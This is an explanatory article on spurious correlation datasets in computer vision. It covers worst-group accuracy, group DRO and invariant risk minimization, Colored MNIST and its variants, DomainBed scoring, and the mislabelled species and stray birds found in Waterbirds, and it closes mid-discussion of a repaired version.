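# Spurious correlation datasets in computer vision and their realism

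## How these datasets are built and scored

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled photographs to assign a label, such as "cow", to a picture. It will use any pattern in the photographs that helps to predict the label, even one that has nothing to do with cows. Spurious correlation datasets test for this. An irrelevant cue accompanies the label in the training images but not in the test images, and the resulting loss of accuracy shows how much the classifier relied on the cue.

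The standard example is a cow on grass, where people mostly photograph cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a commercial tagging service's output for three pictures of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside picture the closest label was "mammal". Three pictures are weak evidence that the missing grass caused these failures, since the beach cow may also have been small or badly lit. Testing this requires many images in which the background varies and little else does.

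Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels, an example discussed in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024). The label is the animal's name. The core feature is what the label should depend on, here the animal's body. The background is a spurious attribute because it predicts the label in training but does not define it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses the spurious attribute, such as labeling any animal on grass a cow, and fails when the correlation changes. Images that share a label and an attribute value form a group, so two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups because they go against the usual pairing. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that such correlations often come from selection bias, which arises here because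 photographers took pictures of cows where cows usually live.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Take 1,000 test images with the same mix of groups as the training images. The counts here are made up.

| | Grass | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 480 images, 475 correct (99%) | 40 images, 2 correct (5%) |
| **Camel** | 20 images, 15 correct (75%) | 460 images, 458 correct (99.6%) |

The classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, an average accuracy of 95%, but it misses nearly every cow in the desert. Those cows make up only 4% of the images, so these errors have little effect on the average. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 5% for cows in the desert.

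The same classifier's average accuracy drops to about 70% when the test set has 250 images in each of the four groups. Researchers call this change in group frequencies a subpopulation shift. Expected accuracy cannot fall below 5% under any mix of these groups, because a weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term. This floor is the main argument for reporting worst-group accuracy. It does not apply to cows in snow, or to desert cows that look different from those in the test set. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when the group is small. With only 20 images of camels on grass, a single image changes the group's accuracy by five points.

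*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) reports that a standard network trained on Waterbirds, a set of birds on land and water backgrounds, had an average accuracy of 97.3% but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which gender predicts hair colour, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

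### Three ways to train

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, usually the inverse of its group's frequency, so that every group counts equally. Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss of whichever group does worst:

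$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, g is a group, P̂_g is the training examples in that group, and ℓ is the loss on an image x with label y. The inner maximum is the highest average loss of any group, and the outer minimum is taken over the parameters to reduce that loss. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

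If the training images have the proportions in the table, fitting the two minority groups does little to lower the average loss that ERM minimizes, because together they make up only 6% of the data. Reweighting gives all four groups equal weight, but it sets the weights by group size, which doesn't always match difficulty. Group DRO responds to the groups' losses instead. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a toy problem with two data points in which every fixed weighting leaves one point with a loss of 1.0, while the group DRO solution keeps both losses at 0.6 or below.

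Both methods need a group label for every training image, so someone has to record the background as well as the animal. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried a cruder remedy that needs the same labels. They discarded images from the larger groups until every group was the same size as the smallest. With the proportions above, that would leave 80 of 1,000 images.

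### Four ways to make the correlation

The simplest method is to add the cue to existing images. Colored MNIST tints handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label. This sets the strength of the correlation to the percentage point and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so a drop in accuracy can only come from the colour. But the task bears no resemblance to the problem that motivated it. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) calls the coloured digits over-simplistic because the backgrounds in ordinary photographs are far more complex than a tint.

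Some datasets, including Waterbirds, are made by pasting photographed objects onto photographed backgrounds, which allows any combination, even ones that rarely occur. But pasting leaves seams that can themselves lower a network's accuracy. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of pasting separately from the effect of the background. It sorted pictures from ImageNet, a large standard photograph collection, into nine broad classes, cut out the objects with an automatic tool, and pasted each one onto a background from either its own class or a random class. A standard network scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds, and 76.3% with random ones. About 6 of the 20 points lost therefore came from backgrounds that pointed to the wrong class, and about 14 came from the cutting and pasting, which could easily have been blamed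 on the background without the same-class control.

A more recent dataset varies the degree of mismatch between object and scene. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed objects from ImageNet photographs, used software to fill in the holes, and inserted other objects that ranged from close relatives of the original to things wholly unlike it. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 points from the best-matched pairs to the worst. The downward trend held in all 35 models and remained after statistical controls for the object's size and position and for visible edges. Bersch and colleagues warn that the gap between their composites and the original photographs may be partly due to the editing itself rather than to context alone.

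Spawrious consists of generated images of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, with no seam between dog and background. Lynch and colleagues wrote a sentence template with slots for the breed, fur, pose, location and time of day, filled the slots at random, and passed the sentences to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. A second program captioned each image, and they kept only those whose caption contained keywords such as "dog". This produced 152,064 images and let them choose which breeds to pair with which places. The weakness is that the images are not real photographs. A caption containing "dog" does not establish that the animal is a corgi, and the template also included "cinematic lighting" and "masterpiece", which describe a style unlike that of most people's dog pictures.

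Image generation can also be used to test suspected spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) does this, starting from questions that a model answered wrongly and a guess at the cue that misled it. Testing 194 suspected cases took 3,880 images and cost about $310. The cues in such a dataset had apparently already misled a model, whereas Spawrious uses cues that its makers chose in advance.

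The last method is selection, in which the maker leaves every image unaltered and only decides which ones go into the training set. *SpurBreast* (2025) does this with breast MRI scans. In one version the label correlates with the strength of the scanner's magnet, in another with the vertical alignment of the image, and a third version without either correlation serves as a baseline. Selection keeps every image real, but it cannot keep everything else constant. Scans from a stronger magnet may also come from a newer machine or a different set of patients, and a classifier could pick up on any of these differences. Selection is also limited by the number of suitable images available. Only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images show blond men, so a maker who wanted more would have to find them.

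### Three senses of "realistic"

Papers on these datasets often call them realistic or unrealistic without saying in what respect. There are at least three, and they come apart.

An image is realistic if a camera could have produced it. Papers use even this sense of realism loosely. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) lists Waterbirds as "naturalistic", although the dataset's makers pasted every bird onto its background. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, note that earlier papers had described partly synthetic benchmarks as real-world datasets.

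The realism of a correlation depends on its strength and its form. In the constructed datasets that Kuang and colleagues examined, images whose attribute matches their label usually make up more than 95% of the training data. Each value of the attribute is also paired with its own label, such as water backgrounds with waterbirds and land backgrounds with landbirds, so the attribute is a strong hint to the label in every image. Naturally occurring correlations tend to cover only some of the images. In COCO, a large collection of images from the internet, skateboards are correlated with men, but most images contain no skateboard, so this hint is missing from them.

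The realism of a shift depends on whether the change at test time would occur outside the laboratory. In the one-to-one version of Spawrious, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training data share a single kind of background, and at test time every bulldog appears on a background that appeared only with another breed in training. Lynch and colleagues illustrate a related case, in which groups of classes swap backgrounds, with two sets of animals in eastern and western Russia that migrate in winter and end up in each other's territory. This could happen, but it seems an unusual reason for a classifier to run into trouble.

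A built dataset changes one thing on purpose, whereas moving a camera changes the light, angle and distance together. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It got 19% of images wrong at those cameras and 41% wrong at nine other cameras in the same region. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error fell to 8% and 20%, but it still more than doubled from old locations to new. Camera sites therefore probably differ in more than their backgrounds, although this is not conclusive because a crop keeps some of the scenery.

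A dataset can be realistic in one of these senses and unrealistic in another. SpurBreast uses real scans, but its makers arranged the correlation. The images in Spawrious look like photographs at a glance, though it is hard to think of a real situation in which its correlation would reverse as it does in the dataset.

### Why "spurious" depends on the task

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. Few machine learning papers use the term that way; of the 287 that Bell and Wang classified, 12 relied on causation. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation holds on new data, and 104 papers used its relevance to the task. Other criteria were whether using the correlation would do harm and whether a person would use it.

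A feature can reliably predict a label on new data without causing it. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. Neither causes the other, but the moon's phase drives both, so the correlation is stable and one could use the light at night to predict the tide. Many definitions of spurious features don't separate lack of causation from failure on new data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes spurious features as predictive in training, not causally linked to the label, and therefore bound to fail on new data.

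Backgrounds can help a classifier as well as mislead it. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) compared a network that saw whole photographs with one that saw only a crop around the object. On Spawrious, whose images show dogs, the crop raised accuracy from 37.9% to 94.3%, as one would hope if backgrounds only mislead. On a collection of fungi, it lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%. Some of that loss may be due to bad crops, since the software had more trouble finding the fungi than the dogs. But many fungi grow only in certain surroundings, so the background can help identify the species. *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2023) similarly found that giving a classifier a photograph's location improves its identification of plants and animals, because it can rule out look-alikes from other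 continents.

The same cue can be spurious in one situation and useful in another, even within a single task. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that sees a neighbouring car brake. On an open road, the neighbour may just be about to turn, and copying it would be a mistake. At a crossing, it may have stopped for a pedestrian whom the self-driving car cannot see. It is therefore dangerous either to always follow the cue or to always ignore it.

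One option is to object only to certain uses of context. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a feature "harmful" only if it triggers the label by itself, as when a classifier labels an image of an empty meadow "cow". Under this definition, it would be acceptable for a classifier to use the forest floor to decide between two similar mushrooms. Worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish between uses of context. It measures errors, whatever their cause, in groups defined by the dataset's makers. As Bell and Wang point out, the makers of Waterbirds assumed that the background is irrelevant to whether a bird is a waterbird, though a birdwatcher might disagree.

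## Coloured digits and other cues painted onto images

The colour of a handwritten digit clearly has nothing to do with which digit it is. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) created Colored MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization* by tinting the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### The recipe for Colored MNIST

The images come in three environments, which are batches of data gathered under different conditions. Two are for training and one is for testing. Every image goes through the same steps:

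1. Give it a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Take the colour that goes with the final label, red for 1 and green for 0. Then switch to the other colour with a probability of 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

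Because the colour depends on the label after the flip, it is as likely to match a wrong label as a right one. For example, a 7 whose label flipped to 0 will usually be green.

A classifier that uses only colour is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, or 85% overall, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A classifier that uses only shape is right whenever the label was not flipped, which is 75% of the time in every environment.

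The most accurate rule on the training data follows the colour and ignores the shape. Of 800 training images, both cues are right on 510 and both are wrong on 30. They conflict on the remaining 260, where the colour is right 170 times and the shape 90 times.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and worked out exactly what ERM learns. The model's prediction always follows the colour, and shape affects only its confidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, the output has a magnitude of 0.89 when shape and colour agree and 0.31 when they conflict.

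Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the real images, with these average accuracies over ten runs:

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| **Invariant risk minimization** | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| **ERM on greyscale images** | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| **Best possible without colour** | 75% | 75% |
| **Guessing** | 50% | 50% |

ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% that colour alone allows, so the network probably memorized some individual images as well. Its test accuracy is far below guessing, but it may still have learned the shapes. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) repeated the experiment in *Fishr*, and their ERM network got 14.0% on the test images. When they removed the colour from those images, the same network got 71.0%, close to the 75% limit, so it had learned to tell the digits apart but relied on colour when it was present.

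### Invariant risk minimization

Pooling the two training environments throws away a useful fact. Colour is more reliable in one environment than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Formally, it seeks a representation of the images on which a single classifier is optimal in all environments at once. This is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty:

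$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Φ is the network, which outputs a score for each image, and R^e is its average loss in environment e. The multiplier w is fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. The penalty has weight λ, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

Suppose the labels are −1 and 1 and the loss is squared error. A network that uses only colour does best with scores of size 0.8 in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time (0.9 minus 0.1) and 0.6 in the other. A compromise of 0.7 is too low for the first and too high for the second, so the penalty is positive. A network that uses only shape does best with scores of size 0.5 in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

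IRM worked fairly well on Colored MNIST, where its 66.9% accuracy was about six points below the greyscale network's. But the comparison with ERM was not quite fair. Kamath and colleagues point out that IRM's settings came from a random search that used accuracy on the test environment, while ERM's were arbitrary. They reran both methods 100 times with random settings, and IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But choosing the IRM run with the best training objective would have given a model worse than one that always outputs zero.

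Kamath and colleagues also found a case where the penalty makes a model depend more on colour than ERM does. They kept the two-bit version but made shape the better cue, flipping only 10% of the labels and letting the colour mismatch the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. An invariant model would output 0.8 in the direction of the shape, whatever the colour. The model that satisfies the penalty exactly outputs 0.96 when the cues agree and 0.29 when they conflict, compared with 0.94 and 0.45 for ERM. When the colour mismatches the label 90% of the time, the squared-error loss is 0.18 for the invariant model, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the penalized model.

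This happens because the penalty only tests whether scaling all the scores would lower the loss in each environment. A mixture of shape and colour can pass this test without being invariant. This one passes however reliable the colour is, so adding similar environments doesn't rule it out. All three models still follow the shape in their final answers, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. The effect was also milder in trained networks than in the calculation, and IRM and ERM had about the same test loss.

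### What the label noise does

Flipping 25% of the labels makes colour a more reliable cue than shape. Without the flips, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would still be right only 85% of the time. The two are equally reliable when 15% of the labels are flipped, and below that rate the most accurate rule follows the shape.

Ramé and colleagues removed the label flips and changed nothing else, keeping the same digits, colours and reversal at test. ERM's test accuracy rose from 14.0% to 91.8%, and IRM's rose from 65.6% to 82.2%. ERM had been far behind IRM and was now almost ten points ahead.

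Part of IRM's deficit may be due to its settings, which Ramé and colleagues carried over from the noisy version. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) also made a noise-free version. They gave each digit a random colour and then kept or discarded the image, with a higher chance of keeping it in training if colour and label matched. This produces the same mixture of images as the original recipe without label flips. ERM's accuracy was again about 92%, but IRM, with a penalty weight chosen for this version, reached about 90%. IRM seems to have no advantage without label noise, and can do harm if badly tuned.

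Colour still reduced ERM's accuracy in the noise-free version. The network of Ramé and colleagues scored 95.0% on grey digits and 91.8% on digits with reversed colours. This is puzzling, because a classifier that used only shape could have been right every time. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives two explanations and proves them for linear classifiers.

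One concerns the size of the weights. Among all linear classifiers that separate the training data, the maximum-margin classifier is the one that needs the smallest weights to give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating digits by shape takes larger weights the more digits there are. A cheaper solution is to let the colour handle most of the majority examples and use shape only to fit the few exceptions. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. If the colour takes the values −1 and 1, its weight satisfies

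$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{colour}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

When there are very few exceptions, r is close to 0 and the colour's weight must be near 1 or higher. Reversing the colour then lowers a score by about 2, enough to turn a correct answer with a score of 1 into a wrong one. When there are as many exceptions as matching examples, r is close to 1 and the upper bound falls towards zero.

The other explanation is that training corrects an early reliance on colour extremely slowly. All examples have a similar loss at first, so the more numerous matching examples dominate the updates and increase the weight on colour. Later updates would reverse this, but they shrink as the loss falls. To test this separately, Nagarajan and colleagues took a set with equal numbers of matching and mismatching images and duplicated the matching ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates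 don't change which weights separate the data, but networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the cue, both with digits and with small photographs.

### Other ways to link colour and label

In the original recipe, the label determines the colour. Ahuja and colleagues compared this with their selection version and two others. In the confounded version, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped rather than on the label, so colour alone doesn't help predict the label. Colour and shape together predict it well, because a digit in one colour probably has its proper label and a digit in the other probably has the opposite one. This relation reverses at test time. The hybrid version bases the colour on the label for 80% of the images and on the flip for the rest.

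| Source of the colour | ERM test error, 1,000 training images | ERM test error, 60,000 images | IRM test error, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection, no flips** | 47.3% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| **The label (original)** | 78.0% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| **The flip (confounded)** | 65.2% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| **Hybrid** | 65.4% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

More data nearly solved the problem in the selection version but barely helped ERM in the three noisy versions, as one would expect. In the selection version, the best rule on the training data is also a good rule at test, and more images make it easier to find. Noise makes the best training rule wrong at test, so adding more of the same data doesn't help. IRM did improve with more data in the noisy versions, but its error in the confounded one was still 44.9%, not much better than guessing. The best classifier that ignores colour would have an error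 of 25%.

### Does any real task look like this?

The images are plainly unrealistic, but the realism of the correlation is less clear. The colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of images, a weaker correlation than in most constructed datasets. Unusually, the digit itself predicts the label less well than the colour does, because about a quarter of the labels are wrong. People labelling photographs of cows rarely make that many mistakes. Ahuja and colleagues make a related point about the direction of influence. The label determines the colour here, but many datasets with human labels may contain nothing that the label caused.

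Arjovsky and colleagues concede much of this. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two students, who conclude that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is often stable and ERM has a good chance of success. The dialogue also includes a closer match for the noisy digits, an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy. That label comes from the biopsy rather than the image, and the image may not be enough to determine it. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, also use a medical example, in which a model may predict a disease from both its causes and its symptoms, and these can vary between hospitals. In such a task, a consequence of the disease could well be a stronger cue than its causes.

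The change at test time is harder to defend as realistic. It is like a symptom that goes with the disease at two hospitals and with its absence at a third. A symptom could easily be less informative at another hospital, but it is hard to imagine its link to the disease reversing almost completely.

The best argument for Colored MNIST is that it isolates one mechanism. ERM fails on it for a known reason, and the two training environments contain the information needed to avoid the failure. If a method cannot use that information here, there is little reason to trust it with photographs. The best possible accuracy without colour is also known to be 75%, so one can measure how far a method falls short, which is rarely possible with photographs. Ramé and colleagues used the dataset to check how their method works. The method penalizes differences between environments in the variance of per-example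 gradients. They confirmed that switching on the penalty also brought the losses in the two environments closer together, as they expected from their theory. They call the dataset a "proof-of-concept" and say that success on it does not guarantee success on real data.

This argument supports using the dataset to check how a method works, but not to rank methods by their scores, because leaving out the label noise reversed the order of ERM and IRM.

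### How DomainBed scores it

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, included Colored MNIST in DomainBed, a software suite that compares training methods on seven datasets. On Colored MNIST, they reported an average accuracy of 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. Neither method was guessing, although both averages are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

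DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn, trains on the other two, and averages the results. ERM scored 72.7% on the environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time, 73.2% on the one where it matches 80% of the time, and 10.0% on the reversed one, where it matches 10% of the time. The first two scores are high because the training data then included the reversed environment. When the 90% environment is held out, for example, colour matches the label in only 45% of the training images and is nearly useless, so ERM learned the shapes. Only the last score measures reliance on colour, and it shows that ERM relied on colour entirely. Salaudeen and Koyejo criticize averages over environments for hiding the worst result, as the average does here.

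A method's average on Colored MNIST can also affect how it ranks across the whole suite. In one comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings by its accuracy in the test environment, though they do not consider this a valid way to benchmark. IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM 58.5%, and IRM was slightly ahead on average over all seven datasets, 69.2% to 68.9%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM would have been almost two points behind.

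Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also note that anyone who knows how the coloured digits dataset works can solve it by turning the images grey, so they rule out using that knowledge. They allow it for the photographs in their suite, where they randomly turn some training images grey or shift their colours. A good score on the digits therefore has to come from the training method alone, but in practice someone who suspected a colour shortcut would remove the colour.

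### Ten colours, corner squares and joined images

Another common dataset, often also called Colored MNIST, keeps all ten digits as separate classes and gives each its own colour. All but a few percent of the training images have the colour of their class, and at test the colours are usually unrelated to the digits. There is no label noise, so shape always predicts the class, while colour predicts it 98% of the time if 2% of the training images are exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues analysed this kind of difficulty, in which a sufficient core feature competes with an easier one and only a few examples contradict the shortcut. These datasets have no second environment in which colour is less reliable, so IRM has no environments to compare.

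| | Classes | Flipped labels | Colour matches label in training | Colour matches label at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 2 | 25% | 90% and 80% | 10% |
| **Original without flips** | 2 | None | 90% and 80% | 10% |
| **DomainBed** | 2 | 25% | Two of 90%, 80% and 10% | The remaining one |
| **Ten-class** | 10 | None | All but a few percent | About 10%, by chance |

The same score can mean different things in these versions. A classifier that relies entirely on colour gets 10% on the original's reversed test set, which is far below chance, and about 10% on the ten-class test set, which is chance level.

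Some datasets place the cue away from the object, as a small square in a corner of the image whose brightness or colour depends on the class. Researchers can then erase or swap the square without touching the object and see whether the model's answer changes. Nagarajan and colleagues drew a coloured line across each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The line's colour was correlated with the class only in training, and accuracy fell by at least 10 points at test.

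They also found that a painted cue can lower accuracy without predicting the label. In one experiment, they added a line to every photograph, regardless of class, and made the line brighter at test time, as a camera fault might. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points. In another, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no link between tint and animal. When all the test pictures were green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They traced this drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which no one would notice by looking at the pictures. A drop in accuracy after a change of colour therefore does not prove that the network used the colour as a stand-in for the label.

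Joined images put two pictures side by side or one above the other, such as a handwritten 0 with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. The dataset's maker designates the vehicle as the core feature and the digit as spurious. A common explanation for shortcuts, which Nagarajan and colleagues review, is that networks tend to learn whichever cue is simpler. The digit is much simpler than the vehicle, so joined images test this tendency directly. But if the digit and the vehicle always match in training, nothing in the data marks the vehicle as the intended answer. A network that learns to read the digits has solved the training task, and it fails at test only because the maker intended it to use the vehicle.

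## Waterbirds and its construction flaws

The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The spurious attribute is the background, as most waterbirds in the training images appear on water and most landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset to test group DRO, and it is now a standard benchmark for mitigation methods. In 2022, another research team found errors in it, including some in the group of images that usually determines a method's score.

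### Making the images

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, CUB provides the species and a mask that marks which pixels belong to the bird. The recipe has four steps:

1. Label each bird by its species. Seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon) are waterbirds. All other species are landbirds.
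2. Cut the bird out of its photograph along the mask.
3. Paste it onto a photograph from Places, a large collection of scenes sorted by type. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.
4. In the training set, give 95% of waterbirds a water background and 95% of landbirds a land background. The other 5% get the opposite kind.

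CUB comes with a fixed division into training and test photographs. Sagawa and colleagues kept it and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs as a validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. This gives the following numbers of images:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landbirds on land** | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| **Landbirds on water** | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
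| **Waterbirds on land** | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| **Waterbirds on water** | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

A classifier that used only the background would correctly label 95% of the training images. Land backgrounds predict the bird type better than water backgrounds do, because more than three quarters of the birds are landbirds. Of the training images with a land background, 98.4% show a landbird, while 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. Waterbirds on land are therefore the rarest group and the one for which the background is most misleading.

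### Balanced test sets and reweighted averages

Sagawa and colleagues put half of the test waterbirds on each kind of background and did the same with the landbirds, which they could do only because they were generating the images themselves. This gives 642 waterbirds on land. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error on that many images is about two points. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, only about 64 of its 1,284 waterbirds would be on land, and the standard error would be about six points, so two equally good methods could easily end up several points apart. The test set still has more landbirds than waterbirds, because CUB has more of them and pasting only changes the background.

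The validation set is balanced in the same way, which is harder to defend as realistic. It has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, so tuning by worst-group accuracy uses more examples of the rare group than training does. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a validation set would normally be a random part of the available data and just as skewed. Here that would leave about 13 waterbirds on land. They balanced the set to compare training methods with stable settings, and expected tuning on a skewed one to be harder and noisier.

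Balancing also changes what "average accuracy" means. Half of the waterbirds in the test images have forest backgrounds, so a plain average over those images doesn't give the accuracy for the training distribution. To get that, Sagawa and colleagues calculate the accuracy in each group and weight it by the group's share of the training set. Waterbirds on land get a weight of 1.2%, so a classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have a reweighted average of 98.8%, compared with a plain average of 88.9%. Average accuracies from two papers are therefore comparable only if both calculated them in the same way.

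### Three landbirds among the waterbirds

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported finding two flaws in Waterbirds while testing a new mitigation method. Some landbirds were labeled "waterbird", an error the team attributed to similar species names, and some backgrounds already contained birds.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, identify the mislabelled species as the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. The wood-pewee is a small woodland flycatcher, the towhee a large sparrow that feeds in undergrowth, and the meadowlark a songbird of open grassland. None of them is on the recipe's list of seabirds and waterfowl, so labelling them "waterbird" contradicts the dataset's own definition. CUB's other towhee, the green-tailed towhee, is labelled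 "landbird", so a different opinion about habitat doesn't explain the errors either.

The mistake seems to affect whole species rather than scattered photographs. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) splits the Waterbirds species into two smaller tasks, one with 36 seabirds and one with 9 waterfowl. All three landbirds are counted as seabirds, making up one in twelve of the species in that group, and the waterfowl task has none of these errors.

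In the full dataset, 46 species are labelled "waterbird", three of them (about 7%) wrongly. CUB has roughly the same number of photographs of each species, which suggests that about 87 test images are mislabelled, half of them on land backgrounds.

These errors do more damage than would be expected from their number. In training, 95% of the wood-pewees appear on water with the label "waterbird", but they look much like the flycatchers that are labeled as landbirds. The background is the easiest way to tell them apart, so training on the wrong labels encourages a model to use the shortcut that the dataset is supposed to expose. At test time, half of the wood-pewees appear in a forest. Both the bird and the background then indicate "landbird", which is correct but counts as an error in the group of waterbirds on land.

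A classifier that recognized every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on that group. It could score higher by learning the wrong labels for the three species, which also appear in the training set, but the higher score would then reflect worse knowledge of birds. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues on the original dataset, the four best methods have worst-group accuracies between 90.2% and 90.8%. The 0.6-point spread is less than a tenth of the share of mislabelled images, so their ranking means very little.

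Some background photographs already contain birds, which can make the correct label ambiguous. If a sparrow is pasted onto a photograph of an ocean with gulls in it, the label is "landbird", but "waterbird" is also a reasonable answer. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed such images by hand. Visible birds are probably more common in pictures of oceans and lakes than in pictures of dense forest. If so, this flaw mostly affects landbirds on water, unlike the wrong labels, which mostly affect waterbirds on land.

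### How much difference the repair makes

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 60% to 80.8% after they fixed both flaws. If the fixes caused the whole increase, mistakes in the dataset accounted for about half of ERM's apparent failures in the worst group, and mitigation methods have much less left to fix. On the corrected images, group DRO scored 89.3%, 8.5 points above ERM, and MaskTune scored 86.4% without group labels. In the results that Jo and colleagues give for the original dataset, group DRO is 28 points ahead of ERM.

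But the two ERM figures come from different training runs. Sagawa and colleagues published the 60% figure in 2019, while Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues got 80.8% from a network they trained themselves. Average accuracy instead fell from 97.3% to 94.0%. Correcting labels and removing ambiguous images should make a dataset easier, so the two runs probably also differ in their settings or in how the average was calculated.

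ERM's score on the original images varies widely. Sagawa and colleagues got between 6.7% and 60.0%, depending on how strongly they regularized the network. Jo and colleagues list 62.6%, and another published run with the same average accuracy, 97.3%, reached 72.6% on waterbirds on land. ERM's score on the repaired dataset is only about 8 points higher than in that run.

By a rough calculation, the corrected test labels alone could account for about 4 points of the gain in accuracy. Suppose the worst group is waterbirds on land, about 7% of its images are mislabelled, and the network with 60% accuracy was marked wrong on all of them. Without those images, its accuracy would be about 64%. The other 16 or so points would have to come from cleaner training data, the removal of images with extra birds, or differences between the runs.

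Correcting the labels of the three mislabeled species in the training set probably also weakens the spurious correlation, so part of any improvement in ERM may come from that rather than from the removal of errors. The training set contains about 72 images of these species, and about 68 of them have a water background. Changing only the labels turns these 68 into landbirds on water, which enlarges that group from 184 images to about 250 and lowers the share of water backgrounds that show a waterbird from 85% to about 80%.

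Jo and colleagues provide a better comparison, although not for ERM. They corrected the labels of the three species and tested group DRO and their own method, which extends group DRO to allow for changes within each group.

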